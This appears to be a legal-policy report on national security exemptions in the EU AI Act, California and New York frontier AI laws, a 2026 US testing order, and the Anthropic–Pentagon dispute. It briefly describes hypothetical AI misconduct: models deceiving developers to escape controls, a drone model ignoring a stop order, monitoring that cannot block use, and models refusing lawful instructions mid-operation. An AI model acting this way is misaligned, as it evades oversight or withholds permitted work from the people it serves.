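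Recital 24 also gives the legislature's reasons for the exclusion: international law is the better framework for lethal force and other military activities, national security is the sole responsibility of member states, and security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The international law argument is convincing for weapons but less relevant to software that searches domestic phone records. The case for excluding that software rests on the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and on secrecy.

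### How national security entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, circulated a compromise text that added national security to the exclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), shows the two versions side by side.

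ECNL objected to the exclusion, arguing that the Act would set basic requirements for AI systems, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and would not regulate security policy. It thought unreliable systems were most dangerous in national security work. It wanted any national security exemption to depend on strict necessity and proportionality, which would have made it a derogation. It also argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will serve only national security, and cited Pegasus, which governments had also used for policing.

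France's part in the negotiations is unusually well documented because journalists obtained minutes of closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes the French representative as saying on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France was defending an exclusion that had already been in the Council's drafts for a year. At a later meeting, eight other states backed France, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary.

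The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Final talks began on 6 December 2023 and produced a deal three days later. A source on Parliament's side told journalists that the battle over the exclusion was "one of the toughest and we lost it". The final text no longer mentions development, so the exclusion depends on how someone markets or uses a system. The final text also added the wording about the type of entity.

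Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could now freely use AI surveillance on demonstrations if they have national security concerns. The Commission's guidelines do not support a claim this broad, because controlling a protest is normally a matter of public security, which the Act still covers. But the police would be the first to judge whether their own purpose was national security, and an outsider might struggle to prove them wrong.

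### An intelligence tool lent to the police

Suppose a company builds a facial recognition tool solely for a domestic intelligence service, which starts using it in early 2027. Because both the sale and the use are exclusively for national security, the Act requires neither the company nor the service to assess the tool's risks, document how it works or test its accuracy.

In 2028 the service lends the tool to a police force that is investigating armed robberies. The tool now falls under the Act, even if the loan lasts only a week, because recital 24 covers temporary use for other purposes. The recital makes the police responsible for compliance, as the entity using the tool for a new purpose, rather than the company that built it or the service that lent it. The European Commission expects a check before the new use begins.

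The Act bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, such as on live street camera feeds, with some exceptions. These cover finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious offences. To use an exception, the police need a national law that allows it, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and approval from a judge or independent authority, normally in advance. They must also register the system and notify the regulators of each use.

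If the police search recorded footage instead, that ban does not apply, but the tool will normally count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk rules cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that made the system. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. This seems to include a police force that starts using an intelligence tool for criminal investigations.

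The police would struggle to document how another organisation had trained the tool. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), spells out what an original provider must give a new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider risks a fine if it refuses. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one, and a company selling to an intelligence service could easily put that in its terms. It is also unclear whether the duty binds a company whose only sale was outside the Act. Without the company's help, the police might be unable to use the tool lawfully.

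The 2026 law also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including the limits on live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
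| High-risk uses, including biometrics, policing and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

As of early December 2026, the bans and the duties on model developers apply, but the high-risk rules do not. A police force that borrowed the tool today to search recorded footage would not yet have to meet the high-risk rules, although data protection law would still apply.

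The police could also rely on the last row of the table in 2028. High-risk systems already in service before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt from the new rules until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The police could argue that the tool entered service in early 2027, when the intelligence service first used it. If a court agreed, a period of use outside the Act would have given the police two more years to comply. A regulator could answer that the tool was not a high-risk system under the Act until the police borrowed it.

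When the police return the tool, the intelligence service can keep using it without being subject to the Act. According to Recital 24, bringing a system under the Act for one purpose does not affect its use for national security.

Enforcement depends on someone discovering the loan, and a loan between a secret service and a police force would be harder to detect than most breaches. National regulators can fine those who breach the bans up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them.

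Hungary made taking part in Pride events a crime and used facial recognition against protesters, and campaign groups asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not relied on national security at that point, but a government could easily do so to claim the exclusion. Such a claim should fail under the EU court's definition, since a Pride march does not threaten to destabilise the state, but a court might not rule until long after the march.

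### Does the exclusion cover general-purpose models?

The facial recognition tool is an AI system, meaning a product ready for use. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, which it or another company then builds into systems by adding components such as a user interface. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to the European Commission, both sets of rules apply to an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, because it is a system and typically contains a model.

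Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The exclusion raises the question of whether these duties still apply when the customer is a defence ministry.

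The Act's wording suggests that the exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes does not cover AI models. Article 2(3), which contains the exclusion, mentions only "AI systems", while Article 2(6), on scientific research, excludes "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(8), on research and testing before release, also names both. A court could infer that the legislature mentioned models where it wanted to exclude them.

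The drafting history strengthens this inference. In the Slovenian text of 2021, quoted by ECNL, the research exclusions mentioned only systems, as the defence exclusion does. Negotiators later added models to the research exclusions but not to the defence exclusion in the same article. The 2026 law amended other parts of Article 2 and also left the defence exclusion unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because that law was meant to simplify the rules for business.

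For most frontier models, it may not matter that Article 2(3) does not mention models. A developer that offers one model to banks, hospitals and an air force has not placed it on the market exclusively for defence, so it would still have to meet the Act's duties for models even if the exclusion covered models. The dispute matters mainly for a model, or a separate version of one, that a developer supplies only to security customers.

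There is a serious case that the Act's rules do not apply to such a model. The opening clause of Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security, whatever entity they entrust with the task, and is not limited to systems. A government could argue that requiring its contractor to give the Commission technical documents about a secret military model would affect those powers. The reasons in recital 24 also apply as much to a model as to the system around it, and it would be odd to exclude a targeting system but regulate the model inside it. Negotiators working through the night may have overlooked the difference between systems and models. Finally, a developer that delivers only a finished military system could deny that it placed the model on the market.

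These arguments are strongest for a model that a state commissions for its own forces and nobody else can buy. They are weak for a commercial model with a defence customer, because the developer would have the same duties even without that customer.

The European Commission's public summary of the Act, *Scope and objectives*, makes the same distinction. In it, the exemption for research before release covers "an AI system or model", but the defence exemption mentions only "AI systems". This is weak evidence, since a summary tends to follow the wording of the law. Modulos, a vendor, also advises that the developer's model duties still apply when an agency uses generative AI in a classified setting, but its reading has no legal authority.

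The model duties apply only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so they do not cover a model trained solely for the Pentagon and never offered in Europe. If the developer also sells that model in Europe, the duties apply despite the American contract.

Even if the duties survive, they bind the developer, not the ministry, so secrecy is more likely to obstruct incident reporting than testing before release. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it. But it can report a serious incident only if it knows that one occurred, and a ministry running the model on its own classified network may not tell it. The ministry's government could also rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to withhold the information.

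### The conflict with the EU court's case law

In its 2020 data retention rulings, the Court of Justice distinguished between what a state does itself and what it orders private companies to do. Article 2(3) of the AI Act covers both. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued on Verfassungsblog that it may therefore contradict the case law. On this view, the case law is part of the EU's primary law and overrides an ordinary regulation. ECNL had raised a similar objection during the drafting.

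Supporters of the exclusion can reply that the Court was interpreting a different law. It relied partly on the ePrivacy Directive's derogation for national security, and the AI Act has no equivalent. The Court had also treated the EU's 1995 data protection directive differently because that directive's exclusion was worded more broadly, which suggests that the wording of each exclusion matters. The AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private entities. The EU also has no general duty to regulate every use of AI.

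The reply is persuasive that the legislature could leave contractors outside the Act, but it does not follow that a government can decide for itself what counts as national security. The Court has repeatedly examined whether an activity really served that purpose, as it did with the Slovenian soldier's guard duty, and it could do the same with a surveillance tool. Article 2(3) is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than a government's attempt to apply it to ordinary policing.

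The Court's distinction also still matters in data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. If an intelligence service's AI tool analyses records that a phone company had to hand over, the transfer must comply with EU privacy law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights even though the tool is outside the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects this to limit the exclusion's effect. But privacy law cannot fully replace a product safety law. For example, it offers little protection against a drone that misidentifies a vehicle if the system processes no personal data.

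Lawyers disagree about how much other laws will help. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted by Maggiore and colleagues, expects the exemptions to have little impact because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, answers that such protection mostly comes after a violation, and that many of the people affected are in no position to complain. Van Brakel's point applies especially to secret surveillance, because people cannot complain about a system they do not know exists.

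Vogiatzoglou also suggests that market forces will limit the exclusion, because companies that supply both security and civilian customers would have to develop a compliant and a non-compliant version of the same system. But under recital 24, a security agency can use the compliant version outside the Act, so one version can serve both. A company needs a second version only if the agency wants something the civilian rules would not allow, and the exclusion matters most for those products.

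### The Council of Europe's convention and national laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also allows states not to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

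The AI Act attaches no such condition to its exclusion. The treaty's condition adds little new law, since states already have these obligations. According to Verfassungsblog, the treaty's explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the condition does make it harder for a government to claim that the exemption lets it ignore those obligations.

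National legislatures have written similar exclusions in different forms:

- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, but only the kinds that a presidential decree specifies.
- Italy's 2025 AI law excludes national security and defence activities, including some police work against serious crime. It adds that these activities must respect constitutional rights.
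- The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 excludes systems used solely for national defence and does not mention national security in that clause.
- Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025, would have excluded products and activities under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

Canada's version would have been the easiest to apply, since anyone could check who controlled a system, but it would also have exempted the ordinary office software of the bodies it covered. South Korea's version lets the government narrow or widen the exclusion without new legislation. Italy's version cannot exempt police from the AI Act, because EU regulations prevail over national law.

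*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) finds that exclusions of this kind "recur across the sample". The sample includes the EU and countries such as Japan, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China. The study does not count the exclusions, and it leaves out defence and national security rules because governments often do not publish them. It is therefore good evidence that such exclusions are common, but not of how far they reach or what rules apply to the excluded AI.

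Schwab and colleagues also found that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, so a defence exclusion there would not remove such a duty. In the EU, whether a developer has to test a model built only for an army could depend on the absence of the word "models" from Article 2(3).

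## American frontier AI laws: state exemptions and federal testing

California and New York impose safety duties directly on developers of frontier AI models. California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put the national security exemption in the definition of the harm that developers must assess, rather than excluding models built for defence or intelligence work. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, also began using national security as a reason to restrict models.

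### What the two states require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, such a developer must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
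- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger
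- let safety staff report dangers without retaliation

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a breach of the publication and reporting duties, or for failing to follow the framework.

New York amended its act in March 2026 to match California's more closely. The two states now require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and has no whistleblower section. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

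That office has opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office's rules were still in draft that month. The act lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. The office cannot remove the security exemption by rule because the exemption is in the statute.

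### The "lawful activity" exclusion

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

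This exclusion entered SB 53 late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among changes made after the committee first approved the bill 10–0. Those changes were meant to satisfy opponents, including technology industry groups. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

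The exclusion is sensible because the definition could otherwise cover lawful federal work. The first danger it lists is expert help with a nuclear weapon, and a federal weapons laboratory may lawfully use a frontier model to design nuclear warheads. The definition also covers autonomous cyberattacks whether or not they are legal, so it could have included a military operation against an enemy's network. A state has little justification for requiring a developer to treat either as a catastrophe to prevent, and the Constitution limits its power to interfere with federal operations.

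But the exclusion applies to a source of risk, so a developer with a military contract is still a frontier developer. It covers only the federal government's activity, and developers must still consider what a foreign army or a state police force might do with their models. The activity must also be lawful, and a developer assessing a model before release may not be able to predict whether it will be.

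The hardest cases involve a lawful operation that goes wrong. Suppose the Army lawfully uses a model to direct drones, and the model ignores an order to stop and attacks a crowded market. On a broad reading of the exemption, the risk came from lawful federal activity, so the developer did not have to assess it. On a narrow reading, a model evading its user's control is not a government activity. The narrow reading seems better, at least in California, because SB 53's definition lists evading a "user" as a separate danger and the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. No court has yet had to choose between them.

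### A model that the military also uses

A large developer that sells one model to hospitals, banks and the Air Force must still test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, since a terrorist might use the commercial version. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief could misuse them no matter where they were stolen. The exclusion lets the developer leave out harm from the Air Force's own lawful operations, but it will rarely let the developer skip a whole test.

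A version built only for the Air Force is a harder case. It remains covered, because the developer's framework must apply to all its frontier models. The developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, and the Air Force appears to be one. However, the developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has some control over when a military version needs its own report.

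The exclusion affects incident reports unevenly, because only two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Incident | Must the developer report it if a federal agency was using the model lawfully? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not if the risk came from the agency's lawful activity |
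| The developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury | Yes |
| Outside a test, the model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the added risk comes only from the agency's lawful activity |

A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that injured one airman, but not a lawful cyber operation that caused $2 billion in damage. This distinction is reasonable, since the loss of control is a malfunction that could recur in a hospital, while the cyber operation is a government decision. But the developer may never learn of an incident on a classified network, as is also true under the EU AI Act. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and neither law requires a military customer to inform its supplier.

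### Contracts and redactions

Another exemption, in SB 53's closing provisions, could matter more for incident reports. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Air Force's contract barred the developer from telling any outsider about malfunctions on a classified network, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the airman's injury to California.

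The word "strictly" suggests that the exemption applies only if the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act. The rest of the act would still apply. But the agency and the developer write the contract, no state official has to approve it, and a classified contract may never become public. The clause could also weaken the whistleblower protections, which otherwise forbid contracts that stop safety staff from reporting dangers. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, adds to the demands that agencies can put into such contracts.

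New York's law has no equivalent clause. Federal secrecy law would still override a state reporting duty, but an ordinary contract confidentiality term might not. A developer could therefore have to file a report in New York that California would not require.

Both laws also let developers redact the documents they publish where other laws require it, or where this is necessary to protect US national security, public safety, or the developer's own cybersecurity and trade secrets. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This works like a derogation, because the duty to publish remains and each redaction needs a justification. The developer decides for itself whether to redact, whereas in Britain a minister has to sign a national security certificate.

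A redaction does not excuse the developer from doing the underlying assessment. The redaction clause applies only to published documents, so it does not let developers redact their confidential incident reports to the state. Neither law gives officials a procedure for demanding an unredacted copy of a published document, although an attorney general could presumably seek one in a lawsuit.

### The June 2026 testing order

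On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals with cyber capabilities, whereas the state laws also cover biological weapons and loss of control. Officials had 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
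2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier draft had set 90 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers find them.

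The order describes this framework as voluntary and sets no penalty for not taking part. It also says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order reverses the choice Congress made in 1987, when it gave responsibility for civilian computer security to the standards institute NIST rather than the NSA. NIST now has only a consulting role. The NSA's expertise is a good reason for the change, and a public test could show attackers what to look for. But the LessWrong post points out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so many of the people who build a model may not know how the government judged it.

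Federal testing could also reduce what the public learns under state law. SB 53 does not count giving someone a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so giving the NSA access for its tests would not trigger a public report. Giving trusted partners access to use the model, and not just test it, would normally trigger one. The report would have to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the developer could redact the NSA's findings on national security grounds.

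### Two models withdrawn, one held back

The government has also acted without a developer's consent. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable.

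Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign countries, but they can also restrict access by foreigners inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to switch a model off for everyone, including Americans.

The government feared what the models could do. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes possible automated cyberattacks on thousands of systems at once, and a government that learned of such a danger after release might reasonably want to act the same day. However, there are doubts about the evidence for the controls. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and no expert-led evaluation was reported. If that is right, a developer could cooperate with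 the tests and still lose its product.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government, after pressure from the administration. The company said it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default", but that it was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, according to a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

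The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The June order requires the tests and threshold to be classified, but it does not require the framework to be kept secret. The framework presumably covers matters such as deadlines and how companies' data is handled, and officials could probably publish much of that without revealing the tests.

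### Is this licensing?

Critics with very different politics think the federal testing arrangement is effectively mandatory. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and the liberal Center for American Progress considers it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a compulsory approval system, as the paper's author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

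Their argument depends on the combined effect of the events of June. The order created a way to submit a model to the government before release. The action against Anthropic then showed that the government could take a model off the market immediately. Any developer that wanted to avoid this had a strong reason to ask first and accept the answer, as OpenAI did two weeks later. Calling the process voluntary makes little difference if companies believe they need permission to release a model.

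The administration denies that it is licensing models, and the order's text supports that denial. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post in which the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The government can also point out that the Anthropic controls lasted less than three weeks and that OpenAI agreed to its request.

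The critics describe June more accurately, but two cases in one month do not prove that every later release needed approval. This is hard to check because the framework is unpublished. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. That term may be more accurate than "licensing", because under a licensing law companies would normally know the criteria, receive a decision with reasons, and have a right of appeal.

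Export controls already have a statutory basis, so it is also only partly true that the government acted without a statute. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly block it otherwise. But the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions under it from the usual federal rules on public notice and from ordinary judicial review of agency action. If the Commerce Department relied on that act, Anthropic would have had few grounds for a challenge beyond constitutional claims.

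OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request. A company that depends on government contracts and export permissions may prefer to cooperate. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would struggle to show that the government had broken any duty to them, and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Anthropic was also in conflict with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily rule out that such a conflict influenced a security decision.

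### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any such law. The June order is not an attempt to pre-empt them. It does not mention state AI safety laws, and its framework is voluntary, so it creates no federal duty that could conflict with a state's reporting rules.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier executive order by Trump suggested several ways to attack laws like New York's, including action by the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The administration is thus willing to fight state AI laws in court, but laws that require companies to publish safety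 frameworks raise different legal questions from laws against discrimination. New York was still preparing to enforce its act in mid-November 2026.

Congress could make SB 53 the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a useful first step but argues that transparency alone is not enough. A federal copy would also include the exclusion for lawful federal activity and the clause on federal contracts, unless Congress removed them. Both would be harder to justify in a federal law. California had to avoid interfering with the federal government, but Congress can set conditions for federal agencies and their suppliers, and could have classified incidents reported to officials with security clearance.

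A pre-emption bill could also remove duties from military suppliers without containing a security exemption. If it barred states from regulating frontier models without replacing their rules, a developer would no longer have to report a loss of control to either state, whether it happened in a hospital or on an air base.

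## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a supplier keep limits on military use?

California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover lawful federal activity, so limits on how the military uses a model have to come from federal rules or from the supplier's contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two such limits in its terms. In early 2026 it refused to remove them, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

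### What the terms allowed

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

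The terms for these customers were looser than the public ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it could not change the model or shut it down once the military was running it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor who mentioned it.

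In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

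### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, extending to all suppliers a demand previously made of one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

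The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media, and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decisions on 3 March, under two statutes:

- Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, the same category that exempts government AI from the civilian rules. The risk must be that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.
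- Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a wider range of information technology. Its definition refers to "any person", not an adversary, and to someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while Anthropic could contest the other measures in an ordinary trial court. The law firm Jones Walker describes these as separate tracks under two different statutes.

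| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Banned military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked the ban, which the government conceded had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
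| Section 4713 designation | Bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### The San Francisco judgment

Lin suspended the first three measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, so once Anthropic had shown that its statements were a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove it would have taken the same measures anyway.

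Much of the evidence came from the Pentagon's own files. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

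Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the 2010 statute. Congress had aimed that law at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no access to a deployed model and that the Pentagon tested each new one before using it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same.

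The government's actions are strong evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude days before calling it a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the press reported that the NSA was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. These actions are weaker evidence against the more modest concern that Claude might refuse a lawful instruction at a bad moment, because a military can want a tool and still object to its limits.

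Lin also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the official conducting the negotiations provided it instead. Lin held that because the government had shown no urgency, it should have given an American company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

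The judgment does not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms or buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

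On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports its main reasons:

- **Risk.** Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent certain tasks, and these had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.
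- **Speech.** The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.
- **Procedure.** Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.
- **Deference.** The President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

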